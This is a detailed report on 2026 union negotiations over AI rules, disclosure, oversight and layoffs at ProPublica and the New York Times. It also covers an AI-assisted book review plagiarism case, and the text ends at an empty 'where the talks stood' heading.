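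The *Mercury*'s code failed because it was too broad and vague and applied to everyone. One part allowed no excuse for inaccuracies and another required prompt corrections, so a reporter who made a mistake could be dismissed whether they admitted it or kept quiet. The board ordered the paper to withdraw the whole code, along with warning letters it had sent to two employees 13 years earlier. The paper could still write a narrower code.

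ProPublica would have had a good argument that its AI rules protect its core purposes, because checking facts, being honest with readers and protecting sources are central to investigative journalism. ProPublica could also have argued that the rules changed little, since its journalists already had to verify what they published. An employer has to bargain only over significant changes.

The other two conditions would have been harder to meet. The ethics code presents its AI rules as guidance for the newsroom, but it also makes every employee, including people on the business side, responsible for complying with the whole code. Some of the wording is also loose, so a reporter could face discipline for not disclosing a use of AI that she did not consider "meaningful".

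The board was willing to tolerate vague wording when an employer was only announcing its goals. Much would therefore have depended on whether ProPublica's principles were a public statement or enforceable rules. The web page mentions no penalties, which supports management's position, but the ethics code supports the union's.

Even a clear win for management would have settled only part of the argument, because the exception for editorial integrity would not let a publisher avoid bargaining over how AI affects jobs or workloads.

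The charge had produced no public ruling by early July, when the NLRB's docket, *Pro Publica* (2026), still listed the case as open and showed no filing after the charge itself. The union withdrew an older charge, which had accused ProPublica of coercive work rules. The docket for that case, *ProPublica, Inc* (2023), shows that the board approved the withdrawal on August 11, eleven days after members ratified the contract. The outcome of the AI charge is unclear, but the union may have withdrawn it too, since unions often drop charges when they reach a deal.

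### The contract ratified on July 31

Members approved the four-year contract on Friday, July 31, 2026. The NewsGuild of New York's *Front Page News* (2026) dates the announcement to the same day. The union described the vote as overwhelming but did not release a count.

The contract's main AI provision requires ProPublica to maintain an AI policy. According to The NewsGuild-CWA, the policy must commit ProPublica to transparency about AI use and to human involvement in implementing any AI tool. The contract also creates an AI committee that will give members a say on technology.

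Neither side appears to have published the full text of the contract. The union's summary lists no ban on AI layoffs and no right to refuse an AI tool. The summary includes smaller gains, such as limits on office attendance, so the union would almost certainly have announced the ban or the right to refuse if it had won either. The table compares the union's main demands with the terms it announced.

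| What the union sought | Management's position before the deal | Announced result |
|---|---|---|
| No layoffs caused by AI | Offered expanded severance instead | No ban announced |
| Bargaining over AI issues as they arise | Rejected it, according to the union | AI committee, with powers not made public |
| Right to refuse an AI tool in good faith | Rejected it, according to the union | No such right announced |
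| AI principles written into the contract | Published them as company policy | Duty to maintain a policy covering transparency and human involvement |
| Disclosure to readers | Promised it when AI played a meaningful role | Commitment to transparency, with exact wording not made public |
| Just cause for discipline and dismissal | Offered terms it compared to those at The Atlantic and The New Yorker | Won |
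| Seniority protection in layoffs | Rejected it, according to the union | None announced, but a 14-month recall list |
| Raises that keep up with the cost of living | Said its pay already exceeded that of many newsrooms | Raises of 13–24% over four years |
| Smaller pay gaps for local and business-side staff | Gave no detailed public answer | Individual raises for about 15% of the unit |

The duty to maintain a policy is a real but limited gain for the union. If ProPublica now dropped its commitment to transparency, it would break the contract. But management apparently still writes the policy, and could probably narrow its definition of "meaningful" AI use without an obvious breach.

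The promise of human involvement is also ambiguous. It could mean that a person must check whatever an AI tool produces, or only that people take part in choosing and introducing the tool, which would be true of almost any rollout.

The committee's value depends on what it can do when the two sides disagree. If it can only discuss a new tool, management can listen to the objections and go ahead anyway. That would be much weaker than the continuing right to bargain that the Guild had wanted.

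The main layoff protection announced is a recall list, which requires ProPublica to give people it has laid off priority for job openings for 14 months. The union called this one of the longest such periods in the industry. The list helps if ProPublica cuts jobs in a bad year and hires again soon afterward, but it helps less if software has taken over the work, because there may be no similar job to return to. Just cause does not solve this problem, since it does not normally cover layoffs made to save money. ProPublica staff appear to have won less protection against AI-related layoffs than their counterparts at Ziff Davis, whose 2024 contract banned layoffs caused by generative AI.

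The union did better on pay. The raises average between about 3.1% and 5.5% a year. Some employees, including local reporters and business-side staff, will receive individual raises, which also address the pay gaps the Guild had complained about.

### An example: an editor refuses a summarizing tool

Suppose ProPublica introduces an AI tool to summarize its investigations for a newsletter. An editor tries it on several stories, and one summary presents an allegation against a hospital as fact. She stops using the tool and writes the summaries herself. Her manager tells her to resume using it, she refuses, and he gives her a written warning.

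Under the clause the union wanted, she would have a strong case. She would need to show that she honestly believed the tool would introduce errors, and the faulty summary would be good evidence. She would not have to prove that the tool was less accurate than a human editor. If ProPublica refused to withdraw the warning, the union could file a grievance and, under the usual procedure, take it to an arbitrator. ProPublica could still keep the tool and ask a willing colleague to use it.

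She would be much less secure under company policy alone. ProPublica's principles require staff to check AI output but give nobody a right to avoid using it. Her manager could tell her to correct the summary, as the policy requires. She could complain to a more senior manager or to human resources, and ProPublica promises not to retaliate against anyone who reports a violation of its ethics code in good faith. But an inaccurate draft that an editor can still correct may not violate the code, and management would decide whether it did. Without a contract, ProPublica could generally dismiss her at will.

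Under the ratified contract, ProPublica would need just cause for the warning, and the union could represent her. An arbitrator would probably ask whether the instruction was reasonable, whether she knew she could be disciplined for refusing, and whether the penalty was proportionate. Dismissing her for a first refusal would be hard to justify. The arbitrator might uphold a written warning, because arbitrators generally expect employees to follow an order first and challenge it afterward, unless the order is dangerous or illegal. An order to use the tool would be neither, as long as she could correct the summaries before publication.

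Her safest course would be to use the tool under protest, correct its mistakes, and keep a record of them and of the time she loses to them. The union could then take that record to the AI committee and ask ProPublica to fix the tool or stop using it.

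## The New York Times: the AI clause proposed in January and management's February offer

The Times Guild opened contract talks in January 2026 with a proposal for a new section on AI. It wanted the Times to disclose its use of AI, keep people in charge of the tools, and get an employee's consent before imitating their face or voice. The proposal would also have let reporters remove their bylines and given staff a share of the income from licensing articles to AI companies. Management replied with a single paragraph creating a discussion committee. In late February, management added a promise not to make digital replicas without consent, but it resisted most of the other terms, including some that resembled its own published principles.

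AI was one of five priorities the Guild announced, along with pay, remote work, health care and keeping union work within the union. According to Axios' *NYT union tells management its AI standards are "woefully inadequate"* (2026), management had tried to present its first offer in October 2025, after a bitter public fight over the previous contract in 2022. In January, management told the Guild that the offer contained its strongest opening package on pay and benefits so far.

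Reports differ on when the old contract ended. *CWA Journalists Open Bargaining at the N.Y. Times*, published by CWA District 2-13, a regional body of the Guild's parent union, gives February 26. Axios gives February 28, as does TheWrap's *AI Emerges as Flashpoint in New York Times Union Talks*. The later date is more likely because Axios was writing after the contract had lapsed.

### How the Times already used AI

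When the talks began, the Times was using AI mostly for research. Zach Seward, who runs its AI team, said in Digiday's *Inside The New York Times’ AI newsroom strategy* that investigations took up most of the team's resources. Before the 2024 election, one reporter had 500 hours of leaked Zoom recordings from an election interference group, which AI tools transcribed into five million words of text. Keyword searches were little help because the people on the calls did not say outright that they were spreading misinformation, so the team used semantic search, which looks for passages with a similar meaning.

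That project grew into Cheatsheet, a spreadsheet that lets reporters run ready-made AI steps, such as translation or quote extraction, on large datasets. One reporter used it to sort a list of 10,000 people who had registered for a tax cut in Puerto Rico. The results contained errors, but they helped the reporter decide whom to call. Nguyen explains in *Inside The New York Times's A.I. toolkit* (2025) that Cheatsheet labels AI-generated columns to remind reporters to verify them.

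Times journalists also used AI to search millions of documents related to Jeffrey Epstein and to scan satellite images of Gaza for signs of a particular type of bomb, according to *The AI fight brewing inside The New York Times* (Sato, 2026). Another tool, called the "Manosphere Report" internally, transcribes and summarizes dozens of podcasts and emails the results to journalists. Willison (2026), who blogs about AI, quotes Seward crediting it with an early warning that part of the president's base was unhappy with the administration.

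The union did not object to this kind of work. Isaac Aronow, an associate editor on the games desk and a member of the Guild's bargaining committee, praised some of it in the NewsGuild's *Inside AI negotiations at The New York Times*. He cited the Gaza investigation and a 2023 article that used satellite images to compare ships' reported locations with their actual ones.

Other tools help staff write or find information. Echo, built in-house, summarizes Times articles. According to Semafor's *New York Times goes all-in on internal AI tools* (2025), the company encouraged editorial staff to use AI for search-friendly headlines, newsletter summaries, social media posts and suggested edits. It told them not to use AI to draft or significantly revise an article, and barred them from publishing AI-generated images or video, except labeled examples that demonstrate the technology. Staff also used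 Google's Gemini, and Aronow said management was pushing hard for Glean, an AI assistant that searches a company's internal documents and emails.

These rules are based on principles that the Times adopted in March 2024, which InPublishing's *NYT issues guidance on its A.I. principles* reproduces. Any use of generative AI in the newsroom must begin with facts that journalists have vetted, and editors must review the result. The Times should tell readers how it created its work. If it makes "substantial use" of generative AI, it should also explain how people guard against bias and mistakes.

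Management's promise not to publish AI writing therefore applied mainly to articles. AI could already draft headlines, newsletter summaries and the alt text that describes pictures for blind readers. The Guild's rules on disclosure and oversight would probably have applied most often to these short texts.

### What the Guild's terms would require

The full text of the January proposal is not public, but negotiators and reporters have described its main terms.

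The disclosure term would have required the Times to tell readers about AI use in its stories. Aronow was most concerned about generated text, but he also wanted the Times to disclose how it used AI in reporting. For example, a reporter might use semantic search to find three emails among thousands of Epstein documents, then read them and call the people they mention. Her story would need a note under a rule covering any use of AI, but not under one limited to generated text. The broader rule might also require a note on every story for which a reporter used transcription software. Either rule would require an editor to label an Echo summary published in a newsletter.

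Accounts of the byline term differ. TheWrap reported that staff could remove their names if the Times failed to disclose AI use in a story. According to CJR, they could do so if someone had used AI on a piece without the reporter's knowledge. If an editor used a chatbot to tighten a few paragraphs without telling the reporter, but disclosed this to readers, the reporter could remove her name under CJR's version but not under TheWrap's. Neither version would stop the Times from publishing the story. The main effect would probably be that editors asked reporters before using AI on their work.

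The Guild also wanted human oversight of any use of AI. Most articles would be unaffected, because editors already have to review them. The requirement would matter more for tools that work in bulk, such as Echo, which can apply one instruction to hundreds of articles at a time. To check such output, Nguyen and a colleague created Stet, which scores every AI summary against criteria that editors helped write and shows human editors a random sample. An editor who reads 10 summaries out of 300 has overseen the system without checking the other 290. The contract would need to specify whether sampling was enough before the Times published the summaries.

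The proposed term on digital replicas would have required the Times to get a reporter's consent before copying their voice. Aronow did not want management to create "an AI-generated robot Isaac talking about sudoku tips" or to imitate his voice. The Times could have kept using a generic synthetic voice for its digitally voiced articles.

According to Axios, the Guild also sought protection against the use of AI in performance reviews. Depending on the wording, this could have stopped a manager from using Glean to summarize an employee's year and pasting the summary into an evaluation. The licensing term would have required the Times to pay 25% of its net revenue from AI licensing into a fund for employees, without affecting anyone's daily work.

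### Management's one-paragraph reply

The Guild presented its AI proposal at the first bargaining session. At the second, according to Aronow, management struck out every line of it and substituted language from the Tech Guild contract.

The NewsGuild says that clause creates a committee "to discuss the potential impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence". The committee must meet twice a year if the union asks. The description doesn't mention any power to approve, delay or stop an AI tool.

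Management could reasonably argue that the Tech Guild's AI clause was good enough for the newsroom. The Tech Guild belongs to the same New York local as the Times Guild, and its members had ratified the clause in December 2024. The Tech Guild's website, *Let's build the future of journalism together*, lists "Generative AI protections" among the contract's achievements.

Aronow answered that the newsroom already had an AI committee, which he co-chaired and which met fairly regularly. Putting the committee in the contract would have stopped management from abolishing it but changed little else. He also said Tech Guild colleagues had found the clause inadequate because it did not require the two sides to agree on anything. In May, the Tech Guild filed grievances accusing management of using AI to monitor its members, according to NewsGuild of New York's *NewsGuild of NY, Tech Guild take legal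 action*. The newsroom also had concerns that an engineering union had less reason to raise in 2024, since engineers do not put their names on their work.

The Guild's next draft restored nearly all of its original terms and added a version of the committee clause.

The Guild was also trying to find out how the Times used AI and what it planned to do next. In a February newsletter obtained by Fox Business and cited in *NewsGuild battles New York Times over hybrid work*, the bargaining committee complained that management had given few detailed answers to its questions about AI, office attendance and other subjects. Management's objections included that the requests were "overly broad" and "speculative". An employer generally has to give a union the information it needs to bargain, but it can object to requests that are irrelevant or too burdensome. Management could fairly call it speculative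 to ask about tools the Times might buy in two years, but not to ask about tools it already uses.

### The disability-accommodation package

On February 18, ten days before the contract was due to expire, management offered to accept the Guild's proposal on disability accommodations if the Guild accepted the one-paragraph AI clause. The Guild's proposal set out how the Times would have to respond when an employee asked for an accommodation.

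The Guild told members that evening that management was "holding disability accommodations hostage" to undermine the union's AI proposal. The Times replied that the union itself had asked it to adopt disability language from another unit's recent contract, and that "the same logic" applied to the AI clause. It called the offer a compromise that would settle both issues quickly.

Negotiators often trade one issue for another, and the Times was at least consistent in offering language it had already accepted elsewhere. But the disability clause was more useful to employees because it specified how the Times had to handle a request, so an employee could file a grievance if the Times failed to comply. The AI clause only required the Times to attend meetings. The Guild could reasonably want the disability clause and reject the AI clause, even though both resembled parts of the same contract.

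The word "hostage" exaggerated the threat, since federal law already requires employers to provide reasonable accommodations for disabled employees. But management was evidently willing to accept the disability language and was withholding agreement to win a concession on AI.

Marc Lacey and Carolyn Ryan, the two managing editors who represented management in the talks, wrote in a memo to staff the same day that they were "puzzled" by the Guild's tactics and that it had "flooded the negotiations with new issues in every session". Earlier in February, the Guild had asked the Times to bring more than 50 excluded jobs into the unit, including audio engineers and puzzle editors. In January, according to Lacey and Ryan, it had said it would not accept a contract that left out The Athletic, the separately run sports publication that the Times owns.

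The complaint is less convincing about AI, because the Guild had presented its AI terms at the first session and management had already rejected them once. Even the demands about excluded jobs and The Athletic fell under a priority the Guild had announced at the start.

The trade did not succeed. By early April the two sides had tentatively agreed on disability language but were still arguing about AI, according to TheWrap's *New York Times Guild Slams Paper’s AI Policies as ‘Woefully Inadequate’*.

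### The late-February offer and the alleged waiver

Management improved its AI offer before the end of February. Lacey and Ryan told union members that, under the new version, the Times would not create a digital replica of a member's "image, voice or likeness" without consent. They said its use of AI would be "informed by" its current guidelines, with room to revise them.

The promise on replicas was a real concession. If the Times copied a reporter's voice without asking, the Guild could file a grievance, and an arbitrator would have a clear rule to apply. The promise about guidelines would be much harder to enforce. If the Times stopped having editors review AI summaries, management could say it had considered its guidelines and then updated them.

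Aronow described management's latest draft less favorably, saying that it again struck out the Guild's terms and now included a waiver, which management's negotiators would not admit was one. He was probably describing the late-February offer, since management was still offering the single paragraph on February 18. The sentence he called a waiver is not public, so it is impossible to say whether he was right.

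A union that agrees to a waiver gives up its legal right to bargain over a subject, usually for the length of the contract. Suppose the Times introduces a tool that doubles the number of newsletters each editor must produce. Without a waiver, the Guild could demand to negotiate over the extra work and file an unfair labor practice charge if management refused. With a broad waiver, the Guild could object but not demand negotiations. The Guild could therefore be worse off with a waiver than with a contract that did not mention AI.

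A clause can have this effect without using the word "waiver". Harvard's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for a contract with one of the university's unions, lets Harvard use AI "in its sole discretion" and lets the union raise concerns at a joint committee. Because this wording makes clear that Harvard will decide, it would probably satisfy even the NLRB's "clear and unmistakable" test.

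An older case from Albany, New York, shows how those rights can matter in a layoff. The *Times Union*, a newspaper unconnected to the New York Times, laid off staff while it was still negotiating with its Guild over how to choose them. The expired contract had called for selection by seniority, but supervisors graded employees on qualities such as productivity and attitude. The NLRB ruled in 2011 that the paper had broken the law by not bargaining properly. If the Guild had waived its right to bargain over the selection, the paper would have had a much stronger defense.

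### Lacey's case against fixing the rules in a contract

Lacey told the NewsGuild that the Times favored safeguards and already had some of the best in the industry, but that it would be "imprudent" to put restrictions in a contract while the technology and its uses were changing so quickly. In an April letter to staff, he wrote that both sides wanted strong standards to protect the paper's integrity and its readers' trust. They disagreed over whether to put "restrictions and prohibitions into a contract lasting several years". He again cited the pace of change in AI, arguing that the Times had to "remain flexible".

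The Times's own tools give this argument some support. Echo started as a way to summarize articles. By late 2025, staff across the company had used it to extract quotes, suggest story tags and help write news quizzes, so a clause written only for summaries would soon have been out of date. A duty to disclose "AI" could instead become too broad as companies add AI to ordinary search and editing software. Mistakes could also take a long time to fix, since the previous contract took more than two years to negotiate, according to the NewsGuild's *New York Times Guild wins groundbreaking contract agreement*.

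But if the contract left out a protection, staff might have to wait just as long to add it. Aronow told TheWrap that without restrictions in the contract, management would have "complete control" over AI. He said people came to the Times because they trusted its journalism, but in his experience they did not really trust AI. Uncontrolled use, he said, would put their trust in the Times at risk.

The Times adopted its own policy on human review in March 2024 and still had it in April 2026, after two years of rapid change in AI. The same rule could probably have lasted through a contract of similar length. Management nevertheless struck out or altered the Guild's oversight term at a session on April 27, according to Aronow.

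Management's concession on digital replicas also weakens the argument, because the Times was willing to accept a fixed rule on tools that imitate voices and faces, which have changed quickly too. It may have been more concerned about keeping control over how the newsroom works than about the pace of change. A ban on unauthorized replicas would have little effect on the Times if it has no plans to make any, while rules on disclosure and oversight would affect editors every day.

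The parties could also have handled the uncertainty with a reopener, a clause that lets either side renegotiate one part of a contract before the rest expires. They could then have fixed a rule that no longer worked well, but management would have faced another round of bargaining and, depending on the clause's wording, possibly another strike.

### Why the Guild did not ask for a ban on AI layoffs

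The Guild's proposal did not include the ban on AI layoffs that staff at ProPublica wanted and that Ziff Davis had accepted. Aronow said the Guild did not need one, because its contract already had strong language on automation and subcontracting. The automation language would protect members if the Times tried to "automate us out of a job with AI", he said, and the subcontracting language made it very hard for the company to lay people off by giving their work to outsiders.

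Automation was the main issue in the Guild's 1965 strike at the Times, according to Time's *Newspapers*. Aronow did not quote the current automation terms, which might forbid layoffs or only require notice, retraining or severance. They might also define automation in a way that fits new printing presses better than chatbots.

Aronow's main evidence was the subcontracting language. In 2023 the Times closed its sports department and gave the coverage to The Athletic, a non-union publication it had bought the year before for $550 million. Front Office Sports reported that the Times was moving about 35 journalists and editors to other jobs at the paper. He said that many of them still had jobs because of the contract.

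That may be true, although the Times had planned to reassign them before the Guild filed its grievance, and it could have had other reasons for avoiding layoffs. The language did not keep the work in the union. According to Awful Announcing, the grievance challenged the use of employees outside the Guild to produce sports coverage, not the closure of the department. In a statement quoted by Poynter, the union said this amounted to the Times claiming a right to "subcontract to itself". In 2026 the Guild was still trying to bring The Athletic into its unit.

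AI could lead to a similar result. The Times could give newsletter summaries to Echo and move the editors who wrote them to other desks. Nobody would lose a job immediately, but there would be fewer jobs for union members once those editors left. The subcontracting terms might not apply, because it isn't clear that a company using its own software has hired a contractor. The Guild would then have to rely on the automation terms.

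Newer contracts address AI explicitly. On May 11, journalists at *Time* magazine ratified a contract that bans layoffs due to AI and requires 14 days' notice of new AI technology, according to the NewsGuild of New York. The NewsGuild describes a broader clause at The New Republic that also prevents the magazine from using AI to fill vacant positions. Aronow did not claim that the Times contract went that far.

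The Guild may still have had a good tactical reason not to ask for a ban on AI layoffs. When a union proposes a new protection and fails to win it, the employer can later argue to an arbitrator that the union knew the contract did not already include that protection. If the Guild had proposed the ban and then dropped it to get a deal, it could have weakened the automation language it was relying on.

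## The New York Times: the dispute after the contract expired

The Times Guild's contract expired at the end of February 2026 with the dispute over AI unresolved, and the two sides had not announced a new contract by early December. In the spring, the Guild used an embarrassing book review to argue that the paper's AI standards were too weak. Management deleted or changed most of the Guild's AI terms in late April. Staff protested outside the headquarters in May and at the paper's anniversary gala in September.

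### The book review

On January 6, the Times published Alex Preston's review of *Watching Over Her*, a novel by Jean-Baptiste Andrea. Preston, a freelance critic and author, had written six reviews for the paper since 2021. In late March, a reader told the Times that the piece resembled Christobel Kent's review of the same book, which the Guardian had published the previous August.

Some of the wording was nearly identical. FlowingData's *Writer uses AI in New York Times book review* (2026) quotes a comparison by the Guardian's Emma Loffhagen. Kent had called the novel "a song of love to a country of contradictions", and Preston's review called it "a love song to a country of contradictions". Both described a character named Stefano as lazy and Machiavellian.

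Preston admitted to the Times that he had used an AI tool to help draft the review, according to TheWrap's *New York Times Cuts Ties With Book Review Writer Over AI Use*. He told TheWrap that he had improperly used an AI "editing tool" on his own draft and had missed the overlap. UnHerd identified the tool as ChatGPT and reported that he told the Spectator's literary editor the draft was too short and he was rushing. Tidying a finished draft would not normally add another critic's phrases, so the tool probably supplied some new text.

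The Times told the Guardian about the similarities and stopped using Preston. On March 30, the Times added an editors' note to the review, according to Kirkus Reviews' *NYT Drops Book Reviewer Who Admits to AI Use*. The note disclosed the use of AI and linked to Kent's piece. By then the review had been online for almost three months.

### What the rules for freelancers said

A Times spokesperson said that relying on AI and including another writer's work without credit seriously violated the paper's standards, which apply to both staff and freelancers. It is unclear what the Times had told freelancers about AI before January. In May, its standards editor, Susan Wessling, emailed all of them what she described as a periodic reminder of a formal policy. Pugliese reproduces the email in *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers*. Some version of the policy probably existed earlier, but the email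 does not show what the policy contained when Preston filed his review.

The May email bans nearly all AI use by freelancers. They may not submit anything that generative AI has produced, modified or enhanced, or enter their drafts or reporting materials into an AI tool. They may use AI for high-level brainstorming or, with written permission, to report on the tools themselves. In *New York Times Issues Stern Warning to Its Freelance Writers*, Dupré quotes a longer policy document that also bars freelancers from using AI to "clean up, edit, improve, or rephrase" their writing.

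Preston would have broken these rules whether he used the tool to draft or to edit. The limits are less clear for staff journalists, whose separate guidelines allow AI to suggest edits but not to revise an article significantly. A staff journalist who accepts 20 suggestions has to decide whether they add up to a significant revision.

### The letter of April 7

On April 7, three members of the Guild's AI subcommittee, Isaac Aronow, Parker Richards and Lydia DePillis, wrote to the paper's publisher, chief executive and senior editors. They cited the book review and called the Times's AI standards "woefully inadequate". TheWrap quotes their warning that readers lose trust when the Times publishes AI-generated work, "intentionally or not".

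They also complained that the public guidelines were open to interpretation and put the burden on writers and editors instead of the company's leaders. They wrote that the Times told staff to use AI transparently but often failed to disclose how it had used AI in stories, and at other times credited AI with work that Guild members had done. The Guild did not identify the stories, so outsiders could not check either accusation.

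The letter contained no specific proposals, but Aronow told Axios that the Guild wanted protections against the use of AI in performance reviews, clearer disclosure to readers, and stronger protection for journalists' names, images and likenesses. He said management had rejected most of the Guild's requests but had proposed a broader standard for names, images and likenesses.

Marc Lacey replied the same day with his letter to staff opposing AI restrictions in a multiyear contract. The Times also argued that its latest proposal already addressed the Guild's main concerns. Nine days later, Guild members brought newspapers stenciled in red with "REAL A.I. GUARDRAILS" to an all-company meeting, according to CJR.

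### Whether the episode supported a contract clause

The book review was weak evidence for the clause the Guild wanted. Preston was not in the bargaining unit, and the Times said he had broken its existing standards. The paper failed to notice that he had used AI, so it could not have disclosed this even if the Guild's January proposal had been in force. Requiring human oversight would not have helped much either, assuming an editor read the review before publication. The byline term protects reporters whose work somebody else has altered with AI, but Preston had used the tool himself.

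A clause aimed at this problem might have required the Times to ask freelancers to certify that they had not used AI, or to check submissions for copied text. The demands that Aronow described to Axios included neither requirement.

But the Guild had a reasonable point about reputation. Wessling made a similar point in the email to freelancers: "Readers do not distinguish between freelancers and staff journalists at The Times". If a freelancer's misuse of AI makes readers doubt the paper, it also hurts the staff's reputation, even though their contract does not cover the freelancer. A disclosure clause that applied to everything the Times published could also have given the Guild a way to act if the paper had learned about the AI use and not told readers. In this case, the Times did tell readers, without such a clause.

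A later error by a staff journalist was better evidence for the letter's complaint about guidance. In an April 15 article about Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney, the Times's Canada bureau chief attributed a remark to the opposition leader, Pierre Poilievre. The remark was an AI tool's summary of Poilievre's views, which the tool had presented as a quotation. The Times corrected the article weeks later and said the reporter "should have checked the accuracy of what the AI tool returned".

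That was a fair account of the immediate mistake, since a journalist should find the source of a quotation before using it. It also placed responsibility on the individual journalist, as the Times usually did, according to the April letter. Dupré notes that Ars Technica, a technology site owned by Condé Nast, had fired a writer for a similar error. The Guild could use the Canadian case to argue for training and clear rules about which uses of AI lead to discipline, though it is unclear whether the bureau chief belongs to the unit. In February, the Guild had complained that the Times wrongly excluded some bureau chiefs in American cities from it.

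Management could also draw some support from these errors, because it responded within weeks with a strict reminder to freelancers and did not have to negotiate first. But the speed of that response does not show that a contract clause would have been harmful, since a clause could have set a minimum standard and still let the Times adopt stricter rules for outside contributors.

### The April 27 session

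Management returned to the Guild's AI proposals at a bargaining session on April 27. Aronow told CJR that management struck out or altered most of them, including the requirement that people oversee any use of AI. The proposals also covered disclosure, bylines and a share of licensing revenue.

It is not clear whether management deleted the oversight requirement or offered weaker wording, which could still be a basis for compromise. For example, the Times might agree to have an editor read every AI-assisted article but not each of several hundred automated summaries.

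Aronow acknowledged that management claimed to care about the same issues as the Guild, but said it had treated the idea of putting the protections in a contract "with scorn and disdain". Danielle Rhoades Ha, a Times spokesperson, gave CJR the same argument for flexibility that Lacey had made.

People with direct knowledge of the talks told CJR that management had proposed terms requiring consent for digital replicas and addressing concerns about AI in performance reviews. The performance-review proposal may have been a recent concession, because Aronow had told Axios three weeks earlier that management had made an offer on only one of his three points, digital replicas. The proposal's wording is not public, so its strength is unclear. A promise that a manager will make the final decision would be much weaker than a ban on using AI to assess an employee.

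In February, management rejected the Guild's request that it tell employees which editors and human-resources staff had contributed to their evaluations, according to Fox Business. Without that information, employees would also find it hard to discover whether a manager had used AI to write a review.

### The dispute over information

The Guild wanted to know which AI tools the Times was using before settling the rules for them. Over the winter, it requested information about existing and planned uses of AI, the use of badge swipes to enforce office attendance, and the exclusion of The Athletic from the union. Management answered few of the requests in detail. It called some overly broad or speculative and others irrelevant or unduly burdensome.

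These objections are stronger against some requests than others. Labor law generally presumes that information about the working conditions of a union's own members is relevant to bargaining. That presumption probably covers a list of the AI tools editors already use and any data those tools collect about the editors. The union normally has to show why it needs information about employees outside the unit, such as those at The Athletic.

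A fuller answer might also have settled part of the argument in the April letter. The Guild accused the Times of both hiding and exaggerating AI use, and records of how staff had produced particular stories could have confirmed or refuted that. The Guild could have made its requests easier to answer by asking about specific tools or stories.

The disagreement later spread to the Times's engineers. In May, their union, the Tech Guild, accused management of repeatedly refusing to provide information about AI. A Times spokesperson replied that the company would answer the latest request in due course, just as it had answered "80+ other RFIs", or requests for information, from the Guild in recent years. Fox News' *New York Times Guild rallies for AI protections and fair contract terms* reports both statements. The number of replies is weak evidence of their quality, since a refusal to give details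 also counts as a reply.

### The May rally

The Guild had organized its first mass email to management in March, when hundreds of employees wrote about the union's five priorities, the NewsGuild reported. *After Nearly Three Months Since Their Last Contract Expired* (Labrie, 2026) describes three actions that stepped up the pressure in May. More than 500 people sent emails, and members protested silently at a staff meeting while the chief executive, Meredith Kopit Levien, spoke. Then, on May 20, more than 100 employees left the Midtown headquarters to rally outside.

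The day before the rally, the Guild filed an unfair labor practice charge because somebody had removed "Fair Contract Now" signs from desks around the office. The Guild called the removal a violation of its members' rights. A Times insider told Fox News that the cleaning crew had taken the signs by mistake.

Jim Luttrell, a senior editor who chairs the unit, said at the rally that staff saw AI as "a threat to our jobs". Fox News' *New York Times staffers rally outside headquarters demanding fair contract* also reports his view that management largely agreed with the union on what the protections should be but did not want to put them in a contract. Lacey had described the dispute similarly in April. The disagreement was probably wider than either man suggested, because the two sides had also failed to agree on licensing revenue, and the published AI principles do not give reporters a right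 to remove their bylines.

### Pay, health care and office attendance

AI was one of several obstacles to a deal, and some of the others would cost the Times much more. Management had offered raises of 3% a year. Raoul Anchondo, a staff editor on the bargaining committee, told the labor newspaper The Chief that this would amount to a pay cut, noting that housing costs had risen 4.4% the year before. Housing is only part of what people spend, so a 3% raise would cut real pay only if overall prices rose by more than 3%. The Guild also argued that the Times could afford more after making over $431 million in profits in 2025. Lacey had told the NewsGuild's president in March that Times journalists were already among the highest paid in the industry.

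The two sides also disagreed about how to finance the Guild's health fund. In a February session, they discussed whether management's proposal would bankrupt the fund. Chris Biegner, who leads labor relations at the Times, said the question was ultimately about sharing costs and responsibility.

Management also wanted to end all guarantees of hybrid work on March 1, 2027. It could then have required staff to come in five days a week and eliminated their contract's three weeks of remote work a year. The Guild asked for data showing that office attendance improved the journalism or the business, and said management's negotiators had no answer.

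On both remote work and AI, management wanted to be free to change the rules during the contract, while the Guild wanted terms that an arbitrator could enforce. AI terms such as human oversight would probably cost the company less than higher wages or health contributions, so management might find them easier to concede late in the talks. The Guild could also be pressed to give up some AI terms in exchange for money.

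### The Athletic

The Guild also wanted journalists at The Athletic to join its unit. Luttrell argued that the Times had closed its own sports desk and now used The Athletic as its sports department, so the people there did the same work as Guild members. He accused the company of taking jobs out of the union to weaken it.

David Perpich, The Athletic's publisher, had answered that argument in January 2025. He said its newsroom was completely independent, with separate leadership, and offered to recognize a separate NewsGuild unit voluntarily. The Times had done the same for Wirecutter, its product-review site. Lacey and Ryan added in January 2026 that a new contract and higher salaries for about 1,500 people should not be delayed by the dispute over another newsroom.

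The outcome will determine who benefits from any AI terms the Guild wins. If The Athletic stays out, the Times could set different AI rules for most of its sports journalists. A separate unit could bargain for its own AI clause, but it would be negotiating its first contract.

By September, the two groups of staff were acting together on other matters. The Times Guild's unit council and The Athletic's contract action team unanimously approved a statement opposing a possible partnership between The Athletic and Kalshi, a prediction-market company. In the statement, which appears in the NewsGuild's *New York Times and The Athletic workers demand company scrap Kalshi deal* (2026), they described themselves as "unionized workers at The New York Times".

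### Management's claim that the Guild was stalling

On the day of the May rally, a Times spokesperson accused the Guild of slowing the talks. The spokesperson told Fox News that the company had made a fair proposal the previous October and had waited 225 days for a response on wages. The spokesperson said a deal would come when the Guild was "ready to engage in serious negotiations on the major issues".

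The figure overstates the delay because it counts from about October 7, while bargaining did not begin until January and the old contract ran until the end of February. Axios also reported that the Guild gave feedback on management's proposal in January, although that may not have included a counteroffer on pay. Anchondo, who blamed management for the lack of progress, said the two sides had been meeting almost weekly.

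Unions often try to settle other terms before they negotiate pay, partly because they lose leverage over smaller issues once members expect a raise. That could explain the Guild's silence on wages. Still, if it had made no wage proposal by late May, management had a fair complaint, especially since the Guild was publicly criticizing the 3% offer. The Times shared responsibility for the delay on AI. The Guild presented its AI terms at the first session, but management struck out every line at the second and, on April 27, struck out or altered most of the Guild's revised version.

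### The protest at the anniversary gala

The Times celebrated its 175th anniversary on September 17 with a gala at Spring Studios in Manhattan. Guild members outside handed fliers to arriving guests, while a digital billboard truck displayed messages about the contract. *New York Times Staffers Protest 175th Anniversary Gala* (Katz, 2026) reports that the protest focused on health care costs and AI. Luttrell said the Guild wanted to remind executives that its members were "a crucial part of the company's success".

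The event led to another argument, which Katz (2026) reported in *NYT Guild Says Staffers Were Warned They Could Be Arrested*. In an internal email, the Guild said that a New York police officer had warned protesters they could be arrested if they entered a restricted area. It accused management of trying to "silence" employees and sent senior executives a letter of protest on September 22. The police often restrict access around large events, so the warning alone does not show that the Times asked for it.

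### Where the talks stood in December

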